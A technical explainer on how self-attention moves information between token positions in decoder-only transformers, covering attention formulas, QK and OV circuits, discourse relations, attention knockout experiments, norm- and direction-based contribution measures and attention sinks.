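# Attention as an information route in decoder-only transformers, and what probing attention patterns can reveal

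## How a decoder-only transformer uses earlier tokens

A decoder-only transformer is a neural network that produces text by predicting each token from the ones before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. GPT-3 and most large language models after it kept only the decoder.

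To continue a text sensibly, a decoder-only transformer has to combine information from different places in it. For example, "goes to the canteen" is a likely continuation of "Bob is hungry, so he" but much less likely after "Bob is hungry, but he", even though both end in the same word. The model's computation at "he" must therefore depend on earlier words. Self-attention brings in information from those words. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the only connection between the next-token prediction and earlier positions. Self-attention also produces tables of numbers, called attention patterns, which researchers can inspect. A good deal of recent work searches them for places where a model relates one sentence to another.

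### From tokens to the residual stream

"Bob is hungry, so he" splits into six tokens: "Bob", "is", "hungry", the comma, "so" and "he". Each occupies one position. The model has a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of tokens, and an embedding matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "hungry" is a vector of length $d$. In the original transformer $d$ was 512, and in large models it can be in the tens of thousands.

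The lookup returns the same vector for "hungry" wherever the word appears, so information about word order has to come from somewhere else. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding, computed from sines and cosines of the position number. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results. Many later models encode position in the attention computation instead of adding it to the embeddings.

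From this point the model keeps one vector for each position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Its value at position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $x_i^l$. They compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. In this way, the vector at "he" can come to hold information beyond the pronoun itself, for instance that the pronoun refers to Bob and that Bob wants food.

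Each layer has an attention part, made of several attention heads that run in parallel, and a feed-forward part, the MLP. With $H$ heads, the update at position $i$ is

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_i^{h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

The formula omits normalisation, a rescaling of the vector at each position that modern models carry out before each part.

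### The attention formula

A head starts by multiplying the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, where hidden states are row vectors, this gives

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

The vector $q_i$ is the query of position $i$, which receives information. The vectors $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of position $j$, a possible source, and the value is the content that the head can pass on. People often describe the query as a question and the key as a label that may answer it. This is a fair picture, but both are lists of numbers, often 64 or 128 long, and training alone determines what they respond to.

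The head then computes a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to mix the values:

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} & \text{if } j \le i \\[2mm] -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O.$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of components in each query and key vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the components of the two vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_h$, so vectors with more components produce larger scores. Very large scores make the gradients of the next step almost vanish, so the head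 learns slowly. Their vectors have 64 components, so they divide by 8.

The second line of the score is the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later positions get no weight. During training, a transformer predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. Without the mask, the prediction at "hungry" could copy the comma that follows, instead of the model learning to predict it from earlier tokens.

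The fraction that defines $a_{ij}$ is the softmax function, which ensures that the unmasked weights at each position are positive and sum to 1. $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the sum back to length $d$ so that it can be added to the residual stream at position $i$.

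### The attention pattern

One head's attention weights for one text form a square table, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position. The table below uses invented numbers for the shorter text "Bob is hungry so".

| Receiving position | Bob | is | hungry | so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **is** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| **hungry** | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0 |
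| **so** | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

If the scores at "so" for the four columns in the bottom row are 1, 0, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 2.72, 1.00, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the weights in the row. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The value vector from "hungry" makes up more than half of what this head mixes together at "so".

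The mask sets every entry above the diagonal to zero, so the table is called lower-triangular. It leaves the diagonal unmasked because a position can attend to itself. The first position has no earlier token, so all its weight falls on itself, and the first row always has a single 1.00 regardless of what the head has learned.

Every head in every layer has its own table. The original decoder, with six layers of eight heads, has 48 tables for any text it generates, and larger models have hundreds or thousands. The size of each table grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head has about half a million weights on or below the diagonal.

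### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The four matrices of a head always act in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} \ \ (j \le i), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_V W_O.$$

The product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is the QK circuit, which determines the attention scores and so which positions the head reads from. The product $W_V W_O$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes into the residual stream at the receiving position, given the attention weights. Implementations keep the four matrices separate because this takes far less computation, but the result is the same.

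Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that where attention reads can be studied separately from what information it moves. They imagine running a model once, saving all its attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the non-linearity was in computing the attention patterns.

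In models with one attention layer and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues found that this split causes errors in heads that help complete the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Such a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep". Its OV circuit receives only "keep" as input, so it raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", and the word "in" or "at" can affect only how strongly it does so. The head therefore also makes the incorrect phrases "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Deeper models have more ways to avoid these errors because the hidden state at "keep" may already contain information from other tokens. For the same reason, an attention weight on a word does not measure what that word contributed.

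Researchers have also used this vocabulary for much larger models. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models with up to 405 billion parameters answer questions about what a character in a story believes. In their account, a QK circuit makes a late token attend to an earlier one, and the OV circuit moves the needed content from the earlier token to the late one.

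### MLPs and the next-token scores

After the heads have added their outputs, the MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length $d$. In the original transformer, the intermediate vector had 2,048 entries, four times $d$. The MLP weights in a given layer are the same at every position. At "he", the MLP's only input is the hidden state of "he", which by then includes any information the heads have added from earlier tokens.

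After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the software that runs the model then picks "goes", it appends the word to the text and the process continues with a seventh position.

Because the final hidden state is a sum, the logits are a sum too (again leaving normalisation aside). Ferrando and colleagues write them as separate contributions from each head, each MLP and the original embedding of the last token. A transformer with no layers would have only the embedding's contribution. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It would give the same scores after "so he" as after "but he".

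### Discourse relations

Linguists use the term discourse relation for the way one stretch of text bears on another. Zeldes (2026), in *DiscoExplorer*, describes these relations as the semantic or pragmatic connections that arise when a text puts several propositions side by side. The two stretches are the spans of the relation, and a word such as "so" or "but" that signals it is a connective. A change of connective can change the relation while every other word stays the same:

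- Bob is hungry, so he goes on working.
- Bob is hungry, but he goes on working.

If "so" joins "Bob is hungry" to a clause saying that he works, hunger is his reason for working (perhaps he needs the money), whereas "but" means he works despite being hungry. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) tests language models on the same contrast. Each prompt is "Bob is hungry" followed by either "so" or "but", and the model must choose between the endings "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed" when only the connective determines which is right.

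Many relations have no connective, and linguists call these implicit. Zeldes gives the example "Kim left when Jin arrived. Jin is upset now." The word "when" marks a relation of time between the first two clauses, but readers have to infer that Jin is upset because Kim left. They can't rely on sentence order to identify the cause, either. Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues (2024), in *eRST*, cite the pair "Max fell. John pushed him." and "John pushed Max. He fell." In both, the push causes the fall. Implicit relations are harder to study in a model because there is no single word whose position a researcher could watch.

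To test models on such relations, researchers need texts in which people have already marked them, and three annotation schemes supply much of that material:

- **Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST)** joins all the clauses of a text into one tree, in which less prominent spans, the satellites, usually attach to more prominent ones, the nuclei.
- **The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB)** labels individual relations between pairs of spans, each typically tied to a connective that is present or that an annotator could insert, and builds no structure over the text as a whole.
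- **Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT)** represents a text as a graph, defines its relations in formal logic, and allows several relations between the same two units.

The differences matter in practice. For "John bought an apartment. But he rented it.", another example that Zeldes and colleagues discuss, SDRT records both a narration and a contrast between the two sentences, while an RST tree allows only one relation. Labels also differ. In Miao and Kan's example, PDTB puts the "so" version under Contingency and the "but" version under Comparison. Miao and Kan match Reason, a PDTB relation within Contingency, to SDRT's Explanation. The PDTB is also by far the largest English resource. *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (Prasad, Webber and colleagues, 2019) added about 13,000 relations to the more than 40,600 that the previous version had marked in *Wall Street Journal* articles.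 To allow comparisons across schemes, *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) mapped the labels of datasets in 16 languages onto a common set of 17. The best system in the competition chose the right label 71% of the time on average, so the task is hard even for software built for it.

### Probes, ablation and activation patching

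One way researchers can use labelled relations to examine a model's internal values is to train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a property can be read from values such as hidden states or attention weights. For example, they could train a probe to distinguish causal relations from contrasts, then check its accuracy on texts it has not seen.

In ablation, a researcher removes a component of the model, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures how the model's predictions change.

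Activation patching replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on a different input. Miao and Kan run the model on "Bob is hungry but" and swap in values from its run on "Bob is hungry so", leaving everything else as it was. If the model's preference then shifts from "the canteen is closed" towards "he goes to the canteen", the swapped values carry at least part of the connective's effect.

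## Why attention is the only link between positions

Eichin and colleagues justify their study of attention with a short argument about how the transformer is built. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a standard decoder-only transformer, the embedding, normalisation, MLP and output steps each work on one position at a time. Only attention takes input from other positions.
2. A prediction that relies on how one stretch of text bears on another depends on tokens at earlier positions.
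3. Information from those tokens must therefore reach the prediction through attention.

They then train a probe to recognise discourse relations from attention weights alone. The argument that information must pass through attention somewhere holds for standard models, but its conclusion is easy to overstate. It does not establish where the model works out the relation, how many steps the information takes, or whether the relation is visible in the attention weights.

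### Cutting every link

Premise 1 follows from the previous section's account of each step. Normalisation is also consistent with the premise, because it rescales each vector using only that vector's statistics. Removing attention and seeing what remains helps confirm that nothing else connects the positions.

Suppose a researcher sets the score of every earlier position to minus infinity, in every head of every layer. The softmax then gives a weight of 1 to the position itself, and each head's output becomes

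$$\text{head}_i = x_i W_V W_O.$$

Without attention, the only hidden state left in the formula is the one at position $i$. Before the first layer, that hidden state depends only on the token at $i$ and perhaps on the number $i$. The first layer computes its output from this vector alone, so its output depends only on the same things, and by the same reasoning so does the output of every later layer.

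The prompts "Bob is hungry, so he" and "Bob is hungry, but he" both have "he" in sixth position. With attention to earlier positions cut, the hidden state at "he" is identical in both runs after every layer, and so are the next-token probabilities. If the uncut model gives different probabilities, the difference must have come through that attention, because the cut removed nothing else.

Attention is still the only link between positions in models that use key-value caches or mixture-of-experts layers. Software that runs a model usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, but only attention heads read from it. Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with several smaller networks and a router that picks among them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that the router chooses for each token separately and that every expert reads from and writes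 to the same residual stream, so the routes between positions don't change. A router that chose by comparing tokens with one another would be an exception.

In an ordinary run, of course, earlier positions do get some weight. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, proved a result that covers this case and checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. For a source position $s$ and a later position $t$, and leaving normalisation aside, they showed that

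$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial\, \text{head}_t}{\partial x_s} \right\rVert \le a_{ts}\, c_{ts},$$

where $c_{ts}$ depends on the head's matrices and on the sizes of the vectors involved. The left side measures how strongly the head's output at $t$ responds to a small change at $s$. The source can influence the head through its value and through its key, and the attention weight multiplies both effects. Applying the bound layer by layer, they proved that if no chain of non-zero weights leads from a token to a later position, a small change to the token's embedding has no effect there.

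### When the argument applies

A researcher can test whether a particular prediction depends on earlier positions by changing the earlier words while keeping the last token and its position the same.

The test can fail even on prompts chosen for their discourse relations. In Miao and Kan's prompts "Bob is hungry so" and "Bob is hungry but", the connective is the last token. A model with no attention between positions could still give different scores after "so" and "but", because the two words have different embeddings, but those scores couldn't depend on "Bob is hungry". At the next token, "he", information about the connective must also arrive through attention.

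A model does not use everything in its prompt. Xu and colleagues studied prompts in open-source programs that fill placeholders with material such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Between 12 and 14% of the placeholders had no visible influence on the output, because the model ignored them, couldn't use them or refused the request.

The argument applies only to one forward pass over a fixed text, because during generation each token the model chooses affects everything after it. If "so" leads the model to write "goes", the embedding of "goes" at the next position already reflects "so", without any head attending to "so" again. The argument also requires softmax attention in every layer that mixes positions. Hybrid models and models with n-gram lookup tables do not meet this condition, and a later section covers them.

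### Moving information and processing it

Information from earlier tokens has to pass through attention, but it need not include the relation between those tokens. A head could deliver information about "hungry" and "but" to the last position, and an MLP there could combine it into a prediction that there will be an obstacle to eating. Eichin and colleagues state that they do not assume discourse processing happens only in attention layers. They chose attention weights because these are easy to collect and scale up.

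Arithmetic provides a clear case in which the two jobs are separate. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, sums of three numbers and restricted where it could move information. They replaced the hidden states after about 15 layers with averages over many prompts. The average at each number's position kept that number fixed while the others varied, so it contained nothing about the other numbers in the actual sum. For the next two layers, they let only the last position attend to the numbers. After that, it could attend only to itself and to the start token, which comes before the numbers and so can hold no information about them.

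The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model had solved. Two layers of attention were enough to move the numbers to the last position, where the model could finish the calculation without attending to them again. Under the same restrictions, it solved only 71% of the two-number multiplications that the full model had solved. Discourse relations may need more exchange between positions than addition does, but the experiment shows that we can't generally infer that attention computed something just because attention carried it.

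### Routes through intermediate tokens

Information can also stop on the way. At each layer it can stay where it is, in the residual stream, or a head at a later position can read it and add it there. For "Bob is hungry" in a model with two layers, information from "Bob" can reach "hungry" in three ways:

| In layer 1 | In layer 2 |
|---|---|
| "hungry" reads "Bob" | The information stays at "hungry" |
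| The information stays at "Bob" | "hungry" reads "Bob" |
| "is" reads "Bob" | "hungry" reads "is" |

The last route never involves a head at "hungry" attending to "Bob". Someone who looked only at that pair of tokens would miss it.

Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, express such routes as a matrix product. With $A^{(l)}$ for the attention pattern of layer $l$, treated as a single head, and the identity matrix $I$ for the residual stream, the entry for the third and first tokens is

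$$\big[(I+A^{(2)})(I+A^{(1)})\big]_{31} = A^{(1)}_{31}\big(1+A^{(2)}_{33}\big) + A^{(2)}_{31}\big(1+A^{(1)}_{11}\big) + A^{(2)}_{32}A^{(1)}_{21}.$$

The three terms correspond to the three rows of the table. The factors in brackets appear because a token can also attend to itself. Lee and Clark proved that this sum, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on how much a small change at the first token can alter the third. The actual effect can be smaller.

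The number of routes grows quickly. A model with $L$ layers has $\binom{n+L-2}{L-1}$ routes from the first of $n$ tokens to the last, not counting the choice of head in each layer. In the six-token prompt, a 32-layer model has 376,992 routes from "Bob" to "he". It has only 32 from "so" to "he" because the tokens are adjacent, so the route depends only on which layer the information moves in.

Trained models do pass information through intermediate positions. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) examines a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on a task where a sentence names one person twice and another once. At the second mention of the repeated name, the first layer's head gathers information about the names, and the second layer's head reads that information. Beckmann and Butlin give an example in which MLPs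 act between two attention heads. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays", one head moves "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLPs at that position combine the two names and add what the model has stored about the man, and another head moves the result to "plays".

Once an intermediate token has gathered information from several sources, a later head can't select the information from just one of them. Lee and Clark point out that the later token controls only how much it attends to the intermediate one. In models where some layers can attend only to a nearby window of text, intermediate tokens may be the only way for distant information to arrive through those layers.

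Direct attention can matter more than indirect routes. For Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues estimated that direct attention from the output positions to a placeholder carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing that placeholder. That leaves a substantial part to other routes, although adding two-step routes to their tool didn't make it more accurate.

### The depth limit

A head in layer 3 reads the hidden states that layer 2 produces, so it cannot read what layer 3 or any later layer produces at earlier positions.

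During generation, the model finishes all its layers at "hungry" before it starts on "he", and the cache holds keys and values from every one of those layers. But a layer-3 head at "he" can use only layer-3 keys and values, which the model computes from the hidden state after layer 2. If the model takes six layers at "hungry" to work out that Bob will probably look for food, heads at "he" can pick up that conclusion only from layer 7 onwards, and any further step has to fit into the remaining layers. Information can therefore move between positions at most as many times as there are attention layers.

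Generating a token gets around the limit, because the token is fed back in at the first layer and every layer can then use it.

Blocking attention in an experiment may have no effect if the block comes too early, before the source holds anything useful, or too late, after another position has already read it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports an example of the second problem, with trigger words that make a model change language. Blocking access to the trigger in late layers alone had no effect. Extending the block to earlier layers gradually weakened the signal until layer 17. By that layer, heads had already copied the trigger's information into the residual stream.

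### Blocking attention in factual recall

The best-known experiments of this kind concern facts rather than discourse. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". Like Eichin and colleagues, they started from the premise that if only attention communicates between positions, blocking the relevant attention should damage the prediction.

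Geva and colleagues tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They used a form of attention suppression they call attention knockout to stop the last position from attending to the subject (such as "Beats Music"), to the remaining words, or to itself. They blocked this attention in every head across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model.

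Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced that probability by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position first takes in the relation, here ownership, and then uses it to extract the matching fact from the subject.

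MLPs did much of the work before that extraction. Geva and colleagues measured what share of the words a subject's hidden state pointed to were related to the subject. Cancelling the early MLP updates at the subject's last token cut this share by about 88% in GPT-2, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. The balance may differ in other models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at this position in Qwen-based models. But they switched off whole attention and MLP outputs, so their result concerns which component builds up the subject's representation, not which positions exchange information.

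Geva and colleagues also describe a weakness of the method. Information may already have crossed between the two positions in earlier layers, which is why they blocked several layers at once. It can also still travel through other tokens. So although a large drop is good evidence that a link mattered, information may have moved between the positions even when the drop is small.

The block also affects the other positions, because setting a score to minus infinity redistributes its weight to them, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes. In the invented pattern from the previous section, blocking "hungry" at the position of "so" raises the weights on "Bob", "is" and "so" itself from 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20 to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from the head reading more than twice as much from these positions.

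Later work has largely confirmed the order that Geva and colleagues found. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used activation patching on four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Replacing the last position's hidden state with one from another run could change the relation the model applied 10 to 16 layers earlier than it could change the entity, such as a country, that the answer was about. Agarwal concludes that information about the entity is already present in the early layers but reaches the last position later. In early layers, replacing the hidden state at the position of "France" with the one for "Japan" changed the answer to match in 90 to 100% of trials, compared with about 2% for patches at the last position. In late layers the pattern reversed.

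Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, extended the blocking method to facts that change over time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should end with Real Madrid, but if the year is 2020, it should end with Juventus. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they blocked attention to the year from different parts of the prompt. Blocking attention from the name to the year impaired recall in early-to-middle layers, and blocking it from the last token impaired recall from the middle layers onwards. Blocking it from the words between the name and the last token had little effect.

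The year therefore reaches the answer by a direct route and by one that passes through the name. To compare the two, Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year at all layers from every later position except the ones they chose. They measured how much opening each route raised the correct answer's logit relative to that of an answer for a different year. In three of the four models, the gains from opening each route alone added up to within 5% of the gain from opening both. In the fourth, the sum fell 7% short. Either route alone helped on most prompts, but their relative contributions depended on the type of fact. The route through the name accounted for 64 to 75% of the combined gain for questions about public offices and 20 to 46% for questions about sports teams.

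Even together, the two routes produced only 69 to 90% of the year's effect in the unrestricted model, so some of it went through other tokens. In a further test, Niwa and colleagues copied only the contribution of the last token's direct attention to the year from a run with one year into a run with another. This restored 37 to 49% of the difference between the answers when the MLPs at the last position could respond, but at most 1% when their outputs were held fixed. The MLPs therefore turned the year that attention delivered into a preference for one club over another.

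These results come from one prompt format in English, with the year always before the name. The order matters because the causal mask prevents the name's position from attending to a year that comes after it.

### From a necessary route to a usable measurement

Attention is the only link between positions, but this does not imply that the weights record what moved between them. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) goes further than this structural argument supports when it describes an attention weight as a number that "directly quantifies the proportion of information" one token retrieves from another.

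Xu and colleagues prove that the inference from attention weight to influence fails in both directions. A head may put almost all its weight on a token and pass on nothing, because its OV circuit maps whatever it reads to zero. A token may also receive a tiny weight even though its content decides the output. They construct a head that divides its attention between a placeholder and an attention sink. The placeholder receives a weight of about two billionths with its actual content, but different content would give it nearly all the weight and change the output. Their bound on small changes still holds, since swapping the content is a large change. A low weight observed in one run therefore differs from the cut described earlier, which keeps the weight at zero whatever the content.

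Each of the 11,746 placeholders that influenced Qwen3-8B's output received an attention weight of at least 0.01 from at least 11 heads, so no placeholder in the data influenced the output without receiving noticeable attention. However, the model often attended to text it didn't use.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compared attention weights on the relevant words with the causal effect of blocking that attention. They used an encoder, a type of transformer without a causal mask. When averaged over heads, the weights were a reasonable guide to which layers mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across layers. Across individual heads the correlation was 0.01, so the weights did not indicate which heads mattered.

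Because attention is the only link between positions, Sightline, the tool Xu and colleagues built, records how much every head attends to a placeholder from the positions that predict the output. For Qwen3-8B this gives 3,456 numbers. A logistic regression is trained to predict from these numbers whether the output used the placeholder, with labelled examples defining what counts as use. Three other language models labelled the examples by reading each prompt and output.

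On programs it had not seen, Sightline scored between 84.1 and 86.7 out of 100 across three standard transformers. The measure weights used and unused placeholders equally. The best competing method scored 4.5 to 6.2 points lower. In a separate test that doesn't depend on the labels, Sightline caught all 476 cases in which the output repeated a distinctive value the researchers had planted.

Averaging the attention heads within each layer, instead of keeping them separate, lowered Sightline's accuracy by 6.6 to 13.7 points. Accuracy also fell when Xu and colleagues forced the regression to treat more attention from any head as evidence that the model used a placeholder. This means that for some heads, heavy attention to a placeholder is evidence that the model didn't use it. On a hybrid model with only 4 attention layers out of 42, Sightline scored 81.1, and its lead over the best competitor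 was no longer statistically significant.

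## Attention weight and information moved

A head's output is a sum of terms $a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$ is the vector that the OV circuit produces from position $j$. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ scales this vector, but how much the token changes the result also depends on the vector's length and direction, which the weight does not determine.

### The length of the added vector

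Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, A and B.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Length of the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The head gives A nine times as much attention as B, but B adds a vector more than five times as long. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern would wrongly conclude that A contributes more to the head's output.

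Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the last column instead:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert.$$

Kobayashi and colleagues tried this on BERT, an encoder, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the heads that attended to it most tended to produce the shortest vectors from it, with a rank correlation of -0.69 between weight and length. The short vectors largely offset the high weights, so the separator added little. For ordinary words the correlation was only -0.06. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, although they did not receive less attention.

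In translation, attention can be checked against human judgement, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. In a German-to-English model, picking the source word with the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer. Picking the word with the longest weighted vector lowered this to 25.0%. A program built specifically for word alignment had an error rate of 21.0%.

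### The direction of the added vector

Length alone can still mislead, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account by measuring how far each token's vector extends along the total output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij} f(x_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big).$$

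Here $o_i$ can be the output of one head or of all the heads in a layer. The contributions sum to 1, but unlike attention weights they can be negative. In the two-token example, if the vectors from A and B point the same way, the output has length 0.59, and A contributes 0.15 and B contributes 0.85. If they point in opposite directions, the output has length 0.41, and A contributes -0.22 and B contributes 1.22. The norm-based measure gives 0.09 for A and 0.5 for B in both cases.

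To compare the measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by each measure and set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero at every layer. With a good measure, removing the top tokens should make the model much worse at predicting the text, and removing the bottom ones should barely matter. They ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Deepseek-7B. Contribution weights did best at every removal rate and raw attention weights did worst. Adding direction to the measure helped more than adding length.

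The main comparison left out attention sinks, because removing them does a lot of damage regardless of what the tokens mean. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution among tokens after the first, compared with 8% for the first token, which is usually the sink.

None of these measures tracks a vector's effect beyond the attention layer that adds it. Later layers may make no use of a long vector or depend heavily on a short one. Even a long vector carries no information about the text if it is the same for every text.

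### Why attention sinks exist

Suppose a head responds to contrastive connectives and the text so far is "Bob is hungry". The text contains no such connective, but softmax still makes the head's attention weights sum to 1. Uniformly low scores don't change this, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. If all the scores are -10, the weights are the same as if they were all 0.

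A head can get around this by putting most of its weight on a position whose value vector is short. Its output is then close to zero, and the hidden state passes through almost unchanged. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls this an approximate no-op and reports it in a head of Gemma 7B for which the start token, which many models put before every text, had the shortest value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the value vectors of sink tokens in LLaDA had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in many words at once and has no causal mask, so the exact figures may not carry over to decoder-only models.

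Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much tokens mix. A deep model that averaged its tokens at every layer would end up with nearly the same vector at every position. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the hidden states if they had removed the start token. Removing it also made the attention patterns smoother. From this account, they predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts would have stronger sinks, and they found that both did.

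### How much attention sinks take

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token in its baseline model received 46.7% of all attention on average across layers, and 83% in layer 21. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports 56% for layers 4 to 11 of 12 in the smallest GPT-2, counting only attention from the second half of 40-token texts. If that attention had been spread evenly, the first token would have received about 3%.

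Other researchers count the heads that have sinks. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) say that a head has a sink at a position if its average attention weight on that position is above 0.3. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at the first position, on texts of 64 tokens. Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B do not normally use a start token.

| Model | With a start token | Without a start token |
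|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B | – | 82% |
| Pythia-1B | – | 73% |

Barbero and colleagues give a figure of about 80% for Llama 3.1 405B, but they describe it in one place as a share of heads and in another as a share of attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the share of heads above a fixed threshold tends to fall as texts get longer, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

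Anyone reading an attention pattern for discourse relations therefore has to decide whether to keep the first column, which shows attention to the first token. Leaving it out and rescaling the rest makes the pattern easier to see, but can make a nearly inactive head look active. If a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the first token and 0.05 to "but", rescaling turns the 0.05 into 0.25, although the head's output hasn't changed.

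### How sinks form

The table suggests that Mistral's sink depends on the start token, while Llama's depends mostly on the token being in first position. Kiya and colleagues looked for what makes the first position special. Giving the first token's key another position's encoding did not substantially reduce the sink in any of the five models. They then examined the causal mask, which forces the first token to put all its attention on itself. Its attention output therefore comes from a single value vector, while the output at every later position is a mixture of value vectors.

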